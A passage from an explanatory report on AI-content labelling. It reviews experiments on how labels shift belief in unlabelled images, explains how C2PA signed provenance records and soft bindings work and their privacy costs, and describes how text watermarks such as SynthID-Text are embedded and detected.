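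For each post, participants answered the question "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?", and the researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of the images that carried it by 0.091, and the "Misleading" label by 0.093. The effects may be so similar partly because both labels explained in small print that the post contained AI-generated media. After people had seen at least one label, they rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031).

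That average combines two kinds of unlabelled image. Genuine photographs gained 0.024, which was statistically significant, and AI images gained 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two gains was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study was too small to separate them reliably. The results therefore do not establish that labels increase trust only in the genuine photographs.

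The starting points also matter. Without a label, people already doubted most of the AI images, which averaged about 0.27, compared with about 0.63 for the genuine photographs. Some of the fakes had visible faults, such as the wrong shape for Tyson's face tattoo. A fake that looks as good as a photograph might gain more from a missing label, because viewers would have fewer other clues. The participants were also unusually skilled internet users and young, with an average age of 31 and almost nobody over 65.

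A much larger study supports the main finding. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI-made images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less inclined to believe and share the posts that carried them, even when the posts' claims were true. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, by contrast, the "AI-Generated" label had no measurable effect on sharing.

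Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found little sign that seeing labelled AI images made people more likely to think that later, unlabelled AI images were human-made. The overall change was close to zero. According to their analysis, the missing label made the later images seem more authentic, but having seen labels made people more suspicious of everything, and the two reactions cancelled out. This is plausible, but it's harder to establish than the overall result, because the experiment could randomly assign who saw labels but not who became suspicious. The overall result also fits the German one better than it first appears to, since both studies found no clear change for unlabelled AI images.

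### False claims with real photographs

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested what happens when a genuine picture accompanies a false claim, which the evidence above does not show. Their 1,354 participants in the United States and the European Union each judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made image. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw faulty labelling, in which a third of the AI images lacked a label and a third of the human-made images wrongly had one. The label read "AI-Generated" and appeared in the top right corner of the picture itself, so it looked burned in to a viewer, although the instructions attributed the labelling to the platform.

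People seemed to use the labels as a shortcut, although the researchers had hoped that labels might prompt them to think harder about whether claims were true. For false claims with AI images, people gave the right answer 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But in the groups with labels, people were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

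The second of these side effects is closer to implied truth than to implied authenticity. People who inferred from the missing label that the pictures were human-made were right, but they were wrong if they also believed the caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that some people assume the platform labels every false claim, or that labels draw attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as reusing a real photograph out of context. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no spillover of this kind for AI labels on headlines, so the effect may depend on pictures.

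### What a missing label should tell people

Some of this inference is rational. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 items, 300 are AI-made and no human-made item is labelled by mistake. At 61% coverage (the share of AI-made items that carry a label), 183 AI-made items are labelled, which leaves 117 among the 817 unlabelled items. An unlabelled item therefore has about a 14% chance of being AI-made, down from 30% before checking for a label. At 33% coverage, 201 of the 901 unlabelled items are AI-made, or about 22%.

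In general, if *c* is the coverage, a missing label multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by (1 − *c*). At 61% coverage, odds of 30 to 70 become 11.7 to 70, which is the same 14%. A missing label in such a feed is therefore useful evidence, and it is reasonable to believe an unlabelled item a little more because of it.

By this standard, the German participants reacted weakly. Half of the images they saw were AI-made, and half of those had a label. Someone who knew only these proportions should have lowered their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled image was AI-made from 50% to 33%. The participants' ratings moved by about two points out of a hundred. This isn't a fair measure of their reasoning, because they didn't know the proportions and could look at the images, but it does suggest that the effect falls far short of blind trust in unlabelled images.

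The calculation fails when labels aren't missing at random. Suppose 30 of the 300 AI-made items are attempts to deceive, and the people who post them make sure they have no label. Coverage is still 61%, but all 183 labels are now on harmless items.

| | Before labelling | Among unlabelled items at 61% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 817 |
| AI-made | 300 (30%) | 117 (14%) |
| AI-made and meant to deceive | 30 (3.0%) | 30 (3.7%) |

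An unlabelled item is now less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake. Someone who relaxes on seeing no label is right to think AI is less likely, but wrong to think deception is too. The average share of AI-made items that carry a label is the wrong number for judging a picture that somebody had a reason to disguise. The same applies to the screenshot of the flooded street, even if the person who posted it didn't intend to disguise anything.

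### Adding up the gains and losses

In the German results, belief in one labelled image fell by 0.091 and belief in each unlabelled image rose by 0.019, so as a crude estimate, the gains on about five unlabelled images offset the loss on one labelled image. Because the 0.019 is uncertain, the true number could be anywhere from about three to fifteen. If it is five, belief would rise overall on a platform that labels one post in ten, which seems to be an argument against labelling.

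This argument is weak because most of the unlabelled posts in such a feed may well be genuine, and believing a genuine photograph is not a mistake. In the German experiment, each person in a label group saw three labelled AI images, three unlabelled AI images and six photographs. By the separate estimates, ratings moved in the right direction by 3 × 0.091 for the labelled fakes and 6 × 0.024 for the photographs, a total of 0.417. Ratings for the unlabelled fakes moved in the wrong direction by 3 × 0.011, or 0.033. The labels did more good than harm, even if that last figure is several times too low.

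The extra belief in photographs is valuable because people tend to doubt too much. In the German study, the real photographs scored only 0.63, and the least believed of them, a picture of Donald Trump in a safety vest, scored 0.53. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 67 papers by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. This doubt could get worse as AI pictures become more common, and a labelling system that restored some confidence in photographs would be useful. The exception is a real photograph with a false caption, where more confidence would be harmful.

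A better comparison is between labelled and unlabelled fakes, without the photographs. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that warnings would raise average belief in false headlines if fewer than a third of those headlines got one. The averages from their first experiment imply about a quarter, and the sharing figures from their second imply about a third. With the German figures, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 11% of AI images labelled, or 17% if the unlabelled fakes gained the full 0.019. Above that threshold, labels lower average belief in AI images.

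These thresholds assume that the gain for an unlabelled item is the same at any level of coverage. It probably varies, because a missing label is more informative when most fakes are labelled. The thresholds also give every fake equal weight, so the average could be favourable even if the labels go mainly to fantasy landscapes and an unlabelled fake picture of a disaster sends people fleeing from a safe town.

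### Higher coverage

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that platforms should label as much AI content as they can. In the feed of 1,000 items, raising coverage from 61% to 95% would cut the number of unlabelled AI items from 117 to 15. But the remaining 15 would each be more persuasive, because an unlabelled item would have only a 2% chance of being AI-made and readers would have a much stronger reason to presume it was real.

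Labelling more AI items helps if the ones still unlabelled are a random sample, but not if they are the deceptive ones. If all 270 harmless AI items were labelled and all 30 deceptive ones were not, coverage would be 90%, and 30 of the 730 unlabelled items, or 4.1%, would be deceptive fakes. Labelling the last harmless picture would not expose them. A mark that deceivers find hard to remove would help, as would a detector that works without their cooperation.

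Coverage also depends on speed. Pennycook and colleagues mention a leaked Facebook email from 2017, according to which the "disputed" tag took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until then, a false story benefits from the tags on other stories while people are forming their first impression of it. A label that the generator burns into a picture is there from the start, but a platform that has to investigate a picture first might label it only after most people have seen it.

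Even if every AI-generated image were labelled, the labels would not flag false claims made with real photographs, because an AI label doesn't belong on a real photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no significant difference between complete and faulty labelling in how people judged posts with human-made images. Each person in the faulty-labelling group saw only a few mistakes, so the study could have missed a small difference, but there is little reason to expect more complete labelling to solve this problem.

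### Telling people that labels are incomplete

A platform could explain that a missing label proves nothing, but the evidence for this remedy looks discouraging at first. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes the implied truth effect as persisting even after participants are told the labelling policy. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told people that headlines without a stamp were either true or unchecked, and the effect still appeared.

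Pennycook and colleagues had also told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. The group with only "FALSE" stamps saw 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 of which were true. If fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the true headlines, 12 of the 20 had passed a check, so the 38.3% of participants who thought that unstamped headlines had been verified were overgeneralising but right about most of them. Because participants had been given a good reason to trust unstamped headlines, the experiment is a weak test of what would happen if a platform admitted that its labels miss a lot. Pennycook and colleagues expect a smaller effect when people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

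Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that AI labels are about origin and not truth, and they call for research on whether this would prevent the side effects. Their survey gives some reason to doubt that it would. Of the people who saw complete labelling, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there weren't any. They may have got the idea from the question itself. Still, if that many people already suspect gaps in the labelling and rely on it anyway, another notice about gaps may not change much.

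### Labelling authentic media instead

Of these remedies, only the "TRUE" stamps have removed the effect in an experiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing whether a "Human-made" label would do the same. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe a similar notice already on YouTube, "Captured with a camera", which appears in a video's description if a signed provenance record confirms where the video came from.

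Positive labels can increase trust in the media that carry them. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an experiment with 6,114 people from the audiences of six major news sources in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway. Each person evaluated six previews of news articles with images, and provenance labels on the images increased trust. The implied authenticity effect, however, concerns images with no label of either kind.

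What a missing label means then depends on how many human-made items are labelled as human-made. Suppose that in the same feed of 1,000 items, 61% of the AI-made items are still labelled, and some of the 700 human-made items are now labelled as human-made.

| Share of human-made items with a positive label | Chance that an item with no label is AI-made |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 61% | 30% |
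| 90% | 63% |

If only a few cameras and publishers take part, positive labels barely change what a careful viewer should infer from a missing label. The inference disappears when AI-made and other items are equally likely to have a label, because the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is then 30%, the same as for the whole feed. Pennycook and colleagues arranged this balance in their experiment by stamping three quarters of the true headlines and three quarters of the false ones, but a real platform would reach it only by luck.

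Beyond that point, people start to suspect genuine items that have no label. The experiment found a hint of this, as people who saw both kinds of stamp became less willing to share unstamped headlines, even true ones. With pictures, this would hurt people whose phones can't sign a file, or whose signed record was lost when they sent the picture through a messaging app. Viewers might doubt a resident's picture of a real flood, taken on an old phone, because it lacks the label that a news agency's picture has.

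The wording also limits what a positive label can do. "TRUE" answered the question people had about the headlines, but "Captured with a camera" doesn't establish that the caption is right. It might make a real photograph of last year's flood more effective as false evidence of a flood today. "Human-made" is even harder to apply consistently, since people edit photographs. One of the fakes in the German study showed the activist Greta Thunberg with a sign whose wording someone had changed, and Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that this could have been ordinary photo editing without AI. A "Human-made" label on that picture might have been accurate, but it would have made a false picture more believable.

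## Metadata and signed provenance records

A label such as "AI-generated" or "Captured with a camera" often begins as data inside the posted file. The simplest version is one line of ordinary metadata, which anyone can write or delete. A signed provenance record is much harder to alter unnoticed, and it identifies the company or product that signed it. But toolmakers need certificates from approved authorities, and the record can help people trace the photographer as well as the picture.

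### A field that anyone can write

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news media, maintains a field called Digital Source Type. It takes one value from a fixed list, so software can read it without interpreting a sentence. A photograph from a digital camera has the value "digitalCapture". For images from generative AI, IPTC recommends "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which software can write into the XMP packet, a block of metadata inside the file.

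Version 2025.1 of the IPTC photo standard added four fields for AI images, covering the prompt, the person who wrote it, the AI system and the system's version. Under the standard, writing the prompt doesn't make someone the image's creator. The current advice, given in *Proposed Fields to Record generative AI details* (Riecks, 2025), is to leave the Creator field empty and name people as contributors.

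All of these fields are easy to edit, and Fomin's *Introducing IPTC's New Guidance on Photo and Video Metadata Editing* presents a guide to reading and writing them. Someone who wants the flooded street to pass as a photograph can change "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" to "digitalCapture" in seconds, and software that reads the file later can't tell who wrote the value or when. Someone could also mark a real photograph of a flood as AI-made. The field still works well among people with no reason to lie, such as picture agency staff who want to find AI images in their archive or filter them out.

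### Building a signed record

A C2PA record can contain the same IPTC value and protect it against later changes. If the company behind the image generator supports the standard, its software takes these steps when it makes the flooded street:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. One of them lists the action "created" with the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".
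2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, the exact kind of fingerprint, and puts it in another assertion. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 256 bits.
3. It compiles a claim, which contains a hash of every assertion and the name of the software.
4. It signs the claim with the company's private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.
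5. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the public key belongs to the company.
6. It packs all of this into a manifest, C2PA's name for the finished record, and stores the manifest in the image file.

The signature directly covers only the claim. But the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one of them contains the hash of the picture, so changing any assertion or pixel causes a mismatch. Storing the manifest in the file changes the file, so the software leaves the manifest's bytes out of the picture's hash.

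A certificate is only as trustworthy as the authority that issued it, so a checker traces the certificate back to its issuer, sometimes through several intermediaries, and looks for that issuer on a trust list. Websites prove their identity in much the same way, with certificates in the X.509 format. C2PA (2025) reused established standards like this one so that existing systems could adopt Content Credentials easily. Certificates expire, so a signer can also get a time-stamp from an independent service to prove that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid.

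If the user now brightens the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor computes a new hash, lists the change, signs a second manifest with its own key and keeps the generator's manifest inside the new one. The old hash no longer matches the picture because the pixels have changed. A checker can confirm that the generator signed the older manifest, but it has to rely on the editor's statement that the brightened picture came from the original. C2PA also allows an "update manifest", which adds information without changing the content. A news agency could use one to add the name of a town to a photograph's metadata.

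The flooded street can reach a checker in several conditions, with different results.

| What happened after signing | What the checker finds | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid record, trusted signer | The company vouches that its tool made the picture |
| Someone changed a pixel and left the record in place | The hash doesn't match | The file has changed, but not how or how much |
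| An editor with C2PA support brightened it | Valid records from two signers | The editor vouches for the change and the link to the original |
| Someone deleted the record | No record | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| Someone replaced the record with one under a home-made certificate | Valid signature, unknown signer | The name in the certificate could be anyone's |

The C2PA technical specification (2026) distinguishes validity from trust. A record is valid if its hashes and signature check out, and trusted if its certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. Anyone can make their own certificate with a famous company's name in it and use it to produce a signature that checks out.

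Deleting an image's signed provenance record, or manifest, leaves less evidence than tampering does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". Changing a pixel produces an error when the record is checked, but an image whose record has been deleted looks like the vast majority of pictures online, which never had one.

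### Hard and soft bindings

The hash in step 2 is a hard binding, an exact link between a record and one version of a file. *Signing Right Away* (2025), which proposes a secure way for cameras to sign pictures, describes a hard binding as a hash that exposes any later alteration. Even a harmless alteration breaks the link, so if a platform compresses the picture of the flooded street to save space, the hash fails just as it would if someone had painted in another car.

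A soft binding is a looser link that can survive such changes. The term covers the two lookup methods NIST describes, a perceptual fingerprint and a watermark that holds an identifier.

When the second platform receives the screenshot of the flooded street, its software looks for a watermark or computes a fingerprint, sends the result to a database and gets back the generator's original manifest. The signature on that manifest is still valid, so the platform can learn that a very similar picture came from an AI tool. The hard binding can't confirm the match, because the screenshot is a different file.

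Recovery is possible only if someone stored the record outside the image. *Lane Provenance* (Bray, 2024) describes an early version of Adobe's photo editor Lightroom with C2PA support, which let photographers put the data in the image, in an online store called Content Credentials Cloud, or in both. A photographer who chose only the image would have nothing to recover after a screenshot. Recovery also requires that the watermark survive or the fingerprint still match, and that the platform know which database to search. Someone has to keep that database running for as long as the picture circulates.

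Soft bindings can also lead to the wrong record. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* puts the rate of chance matches for PDQ, a widely used fingerprinting method, at around one in a million. If that is the rate for each comparison, searching a database of 50 million pictures would turn up about 50 false matches, so a person or software has to compare the pictures afterwards. With watermarks, someone can copy the watermark from one picture to another so that the second picture leads to the first one's record. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes defending against this by including data about the original picture's appearance in the record, so that software can test whether the picture in question is similar enough.

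### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from a trusted signer proves that whoever controlled a particular private key signed the provenance record, and that neither the record nor the content has changed since. The certificate shows that an accepted authority had linked the key to a particular company or product. None of this proves that the record is correct or complete, or that a picture's caption is true.

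C2PA's guiding principles deliberately limit the check to whether provenance statements belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering". They rule out judging whether the provenance data is "good" or "bad". *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity.

Bray (2025), in *C2PA Investigations*, gives a harmless example of a signed record that is wrong. Bray used Lightroom to crop and brighten a picture that a friend, Rob, had taken with a Leica camera. Leica's part of the record had the wrong capture date because Rob hadn't set the camera's clock. It also listed a focal length of zero and an adapter that Rob was fairly sure he hadn't used. The signature guarantees only that nobody has altered these entries since the camera recorded them.

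Validly signed content can also contain more serious errors. In March 2024 the BBC began publishing Content Credentials with some of its news videos. Within weeks it had to correct one of them, a report on gang violence in Haiti, because its gunfire sounds were misleading. The credentials could correctly identify the BBC as the publisher without revealing anything about the soundtrack.

A camera's signature has a similar gap. Someone could display the flooded street on a large screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The record would correctly show that a camera took the photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks for this trick by testing whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat screen. The check can't detect a staged scene or a real flood photographed in another town.

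According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a credential from a Claude model signals that Claude processed the file. People use Claude to convert and edit files they made themselves, so the credential may appear on work that is mostly human. A platform that labeled every file with such a credential "AI-generated" would mislabel some of that work.

A record of AI use is generally more believable than a record of camera capture, even if both signatures are equally secure, because more people would gain from passing off an AI picture as a photograph than the reverse. A politician embarrassed by a genuine recording might be an exception. The risk of forgery is therefore greatest when people use the standard to prove that something is real. For AI disclosure, the more common problem is a missing record, or a valid one that omits the AI step.

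### Adoption by late 2026

C2PA released version 2.5 of its specification on 9 October 2026. Recent versions have extended the standard well beyond photographs. According to C2PA, version 2.3, from January 2026, added live video, plain text documents, and more specific descriptions of edits such as resizing.

A company can follow the specification without anyone checking its work, so C2PA set up a conformance programme, which opened fully in October 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition founded by Adobe that promotes the standard, wants the programme to ensure that tools from different companies behave predictably and can read one another's records (*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*). Products that pass can get certificates that lead back to C2PA's official trust list. That list replaced an interim one, which Quinn (2025) said would be frozen on 1 January 2026.

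AI companies have adopted the standard widely. OpenAI has signed images since early 2024, and Google's Gemini has since 2025. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to supported file types, such as PNG and JPEG, from every currently listed Claude model. Products from OpenAI, Google and Stability AI have passed the conformance programme. Many other AI tools sign without having passed it, including Adobe's Firefly, one of the first to do so.

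As of 2026, no dedicated camera had passed the programme, although some can sign their pictures. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so in October 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon later added signing to some models. Sony co-chairs C2PA's steering committee, but its cameras use certificates from Sony's own list, and its service for photographers covers only still images. The camera app on Google's recent Pixel phones has passed.

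A platform that accepts only the official list may recognise an AI picture from ChatGPT but treat the signature on a press photographer's picture as unknown. That is acceptable for disclosing AI use but awkward for proving that a photograph is real.

Some publishers are experimenting with their own records. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a trial that the UK government began on some of its content in October 2026. A government has a good reason to sign its content, because readers want to verify that it really came from the government.

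### Who can get a trusted signature

A photographer whose phone signs pictures usually pays nothing extra, because the company that makes the software arranges the certificate. The expense falls on toolmakers and on publishers that want to sign under their own name. Approved authorities generally charge for certificates, and a product must meet the programme's requirements before it can get one. The cost is negligible for a large company but may matter to a volunteer project or a small newsroom.

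Open-source software has an additional problem because anyone can inspect and modify it, so developers can't simply hide a private key inside. One open-source camera app, Proofmode Capture, has passed the programme, but on Android it depends on a Google service that checks whether the phone and app are intact.

The trust list also gives its managers considerable power. If they refuse or remove an authority, records signed under it remain mathematically valid but are not trusted. Some central control is useful, because a list that admitted everyone would again accept home-made certificates. A checker can add other authorities, but Quinn notes that each implementer decides whether to do so. Two checkers can therefore give different results for the same Leica photograph, and most viewers won't know why.

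Goedecke estimates that a C2PA record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes per record, a billion pictures would need an extra 100 terabytes of storage, and a platform would have to send the extra data each time someone opened a picture. This gives platforms a financial reason to discard records, apart from any concern about privacy.

### Tracing photographers and sources

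Under C2PA's guiding principles, creators control whether to include provenance data and which data to include. That control weakens once employers, customers or platforms expect a record.

Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her international distributors require it. During setup, the software asked for her name, email address and country, and she entered them. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. The footage contains no AI, but the signed record could reveal her as the source.

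Provenance metadata can reveal who took a photograph even if the file contains no name. For example, if a camera used the same certificate for every picture, anyone could link an anonymous photograph of a protest to one on the owner's public website by comparing their certificates. A serial number or a distinctive combination of equipment, place and time can have the same effect. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025) examines this problem in news organisations, whose field journalists may face physical danger if such details get out.

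C2PA's own harms modelling lists loss of control over personal information, and the suppression of free speech that can follow, among the technology's possible unintended results. Quinn reports that C2PA removed the identity of people and organisations from the core specification in version 2.0, released in January 2024, and that a separate group now handles statements about identity. The specification also allows redaction, so a newsroom can remove an assertion such as a location before it publishes a picture.

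These changes reduce the risk but don't remove it. A redaction protects only copies made afterwards. Soft bindings, which can restore a lost AI disclosure, add another risk. A source who strips a record for safety may not realise that a watermark in the picture still leads to a stored copy, which could restore a detail they tried to delete.

In September 2025, the World Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, published *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review of the whole system. Kaye and Dixon treat privacy and trust as connected because C2PA presents its metadata as signals for judging whether content is trustworthy. They warn that missing metadata can then count against a picture, so someone who leaves out the record to stay safe may lose credibility. The review doesn't cover the conformance programme, which had only just begun.

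Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, expects that platforms may soon flag or prioritise files with a verified origin, and compares this to the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS. Browsers eventually began to warn people about sites without a certificate, which was reasonable because almost any site could get one for free. The comparison is helpful but a little worrying, because a witness to police violence may have a much better reason to leave a file unsigned than a website has to go without a certificate.

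### Signing without giving a name

Anonymous signing is meant to preserve proof of origin while hiding who or what signed. Paquin describes methods that range from pseudonymity to full anonymity, and the right one depends on whom the signer needs to hide from. One of Paquin's examples is an artist like Banksy, who wants people to recognise all of the work as one person's without learning who that person is. A reusable certificate under a pseudonym is enough for that. It would be a poor choice for a protest photographer, because anyone who linked one picture to the photographer could link all the others signed with the same certificate.

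A device can instead use a fresh certificate for each picture, which prevents outsiders from linking the pictures to each other, though the authority that issued the certificates may still be able to. Paquin also considers a whistleblower who signs recordings with a credential issued by an employer and doesn't want even the employer to be able to trace them. That requires a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The whistleblower could prove that someone with a valid credential from the company signed the recording without revealing which employee it was.

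Version 2.0 of C2PA's core specification, as Paquin described it, accepts only X.509 certificates for signing claims, so the strongest methods need an additional layer or a change to the standard. Microsoft has released an open-source prototype of these methods. *Anonymous C2PA* (Merrill and Scheffler, 2026) examines whether anonymous signing is feasible on a large scale. One difficulty is blocking a stolen key. In an ordinary system the authority cancels the certificate, but in an anonymous one it must exclude the stolen key without being able to see which pictures were signed with it.

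A signer can also hide a fact while proving something useful about it. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* presents an early prototype that lets a photographer prove a picture was taken within a certain distance of a public landmark without revealing the coordinates. Viewers of a real flood photograph could confirm the town without learning which house the photographer was standing in.

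Apple took a different route with Reference Image, announced in September 2026. In the announcement, Apple (2026) criticised C2PA-based systems for attaching metadata after capture, which leaves them vulnerable at every later step, and for potentially tying a picture to a device or a person. The first criticism is partly fair, because a checker can detect an edit that breaks a signature but not a false history signed by a compromised editor. It applies less well to cameras that sign at capture.

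In Apple's opt-in Reference mode, a new sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro's main camera signs the pixel data at capture, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers develop the data into an unalterable reference image, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026). People can then compare a published picture with the reference to see what the camera originally captured. Apple promises that the reference is a real photograph taken by a real iPhone sensor during a specific period, without requiring the photographer's name. But viewers have to trust Apple's hardware and servers instead of C2PA's list of authorities, and the feature launched with restrictions in China and the European Union.

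## Invisible watermarks

Copying text doesn't copy its metadata, so any signed record is lost. Suppose the person who made the picture of the flooded street also asks a chatbot for a short eyewitness report and pastes it into the post. Any disclosure that comes with the report has to be in the words themselves.

Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which hides a pattern in a model's choice of words as it writes. Google's Gemini chatbot has used it since 2024. A cruder way to recognise AI text is to store everything a model writes and search for a match, but that would mean keeping every user's conversations, as the researchers point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Another is to swap in synonyms or add unusual characters after the model has finished, but readers may notice the changes.

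### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each position, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The water in the street was", for example, the model might give "brown" a 60% chance and "muddy" 40%. Either word would do, so it makes little difference to the reader where the randomness comes from. SynthID-Text takes it from a secret key:

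1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens and computes a number from them, the seed. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same seed, but nobody can predict it without the key.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a row of scores. Each score is 0 or 1, as unpredictable as a coin flip to anyone without the key.
3. It draws candidates for the next token using the model's own probabilities. Eight draws might produce "brown" five times and "muddy" three times.
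4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first score goes through, and chance settles any tie.
5. The winners meet in a second round, which uses the second score, and so on until one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

A tournament with eight candidates has three rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the probabilities of the outcome without drawing every candidate. On a small Google model, this slowed writing by 0.57%.

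The detector repeats the first two steps for every token in a suspicious text, looks up the scores of the token that appears there, and averages all the scores. In ordinary text, about half the scores are 1, so the average is close to 0.5. In watermarked text the average is higher, because high-scoring tokens were more likely to be chosen. The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model, so it takes little computing power to run. The researchers set the detection threshold at an average that only 1% of the human-written texts they tested exceeded.

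### Why the average choice stays the same

A system that favours some words may well change what the model writes in any one sentence, but the changes cancel out on average. The simplest case is a single round between two candidates, "brown" and "muddy", whose scores have four equally likely combinations.

| Score of "brown" | Score of "muddy" | Chance that "brown" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
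| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |

When only "brown" has a score of 1, it loses only if both draws are "muddy", a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When only "muddy" has a score of 1, "brown" wins only if both draws are "brown", a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Averaged over the four rows, "brown" wins 60% of the time, the same probability the model originally gave it. But the winning word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% in ordinary text, and the detector measures that difference.

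The same holds for any number of words. If a word has probability *p* and score *g*, and *G* is the total probability of all words with a score of 1, the word wins a round with probability *p*(1 + *g* − *G*). Over many seeds, *g* and *G* both average one half, so they cancel and leave *p*. Each later round applies the same rule to the previous round's result. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorems for one round and for multiple rounds.

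With three candidates in each match, the cancellation fails. "Brown" would then win 58.8% of the time on average, so the rarer word would become slightly more likely. SynthID-Text can also run this way, which strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces quality. Gemini uses the two-candidate version.

The guarantee holds only on average over many seeds. A given key and run of four tokens always push the next choice in the same direction. If the same four tokens came up repeatedly in one answer, the push would repeat too, and could even trap the model in a loop. The software therefore switches the watermark off wherever those four tokens have already appeared in the answer. It doesn't do this across separate answers, so two replies to the same question are somewhat more alike than they would otherwise be.

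### Why length matters

A simpler scheme, similar to the one in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), makes the effect of length easier to calculate. At each position, the key marks half of all words as favoured, and the model chooses those words more often. Someone writing without the key will use favoured words about half the time, while the model might use them, say, 60% of the time.

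A human-written text of *n* words contains *n*/2 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. The watermarked text contains 0.1*n* more, which puts it 0.2√*n* standard deviations above the human average.

| Words | Favoured words expected by chance | Favoured words found | Standard deviations above chance | How often a human-written text would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
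| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 350 |
| 800 | 400 | 480 | 5.7 | Roughly 1 in 100 million |

Every row has the same proportion of favoured words, and only the amount of evidence changes. At a false-positive rate of one in 350, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays of 200 words would flag nearly 30 of them. Mixing in human writing weakens the evidence quickly. If a person wrote half of the 800-word text, the score would fall from 5.7 to 2.8, the same as for a 200-word text that the model wrote alone.

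Most words in real text leave little room for choice. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) finds eight places in a 55-word sample paragraph where a similar word could have worked. In its illustration, seven of the eight match the key when the text has a watermark, and four match when it doesn't. If each place had an even chance of matching, at least seven would match about one time in 28, so a paragraph of that length gives only weak evidence of a watermark.

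*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own text watermark, textGrain. With a false-positive target of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. As the title suggests, editing makes detection much less reliable.

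### Facts, code and proofreading

OpenAI's detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less freedom to choose its words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Only "Mathematica" can come next, so there is no word choice for a watermark to influence.

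The tournament's signal weakens quickly as the model becomes more certain of the next word. When the model is split 60–40 between two words, 62% of single-round winners have a score of 1. When it is split 99–1, the figure is 50.5%. A text made entirely of 99–1 choices would need more than 80,000 words to match the score of the 200-word text in the table.

Code also leaves less room for a watermark, because a program may break if one term is wrong. Anthropic expects less watermarking in code than in most other text, though comments and arbitrary names leave some choice. Better models may leave less room too. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further.

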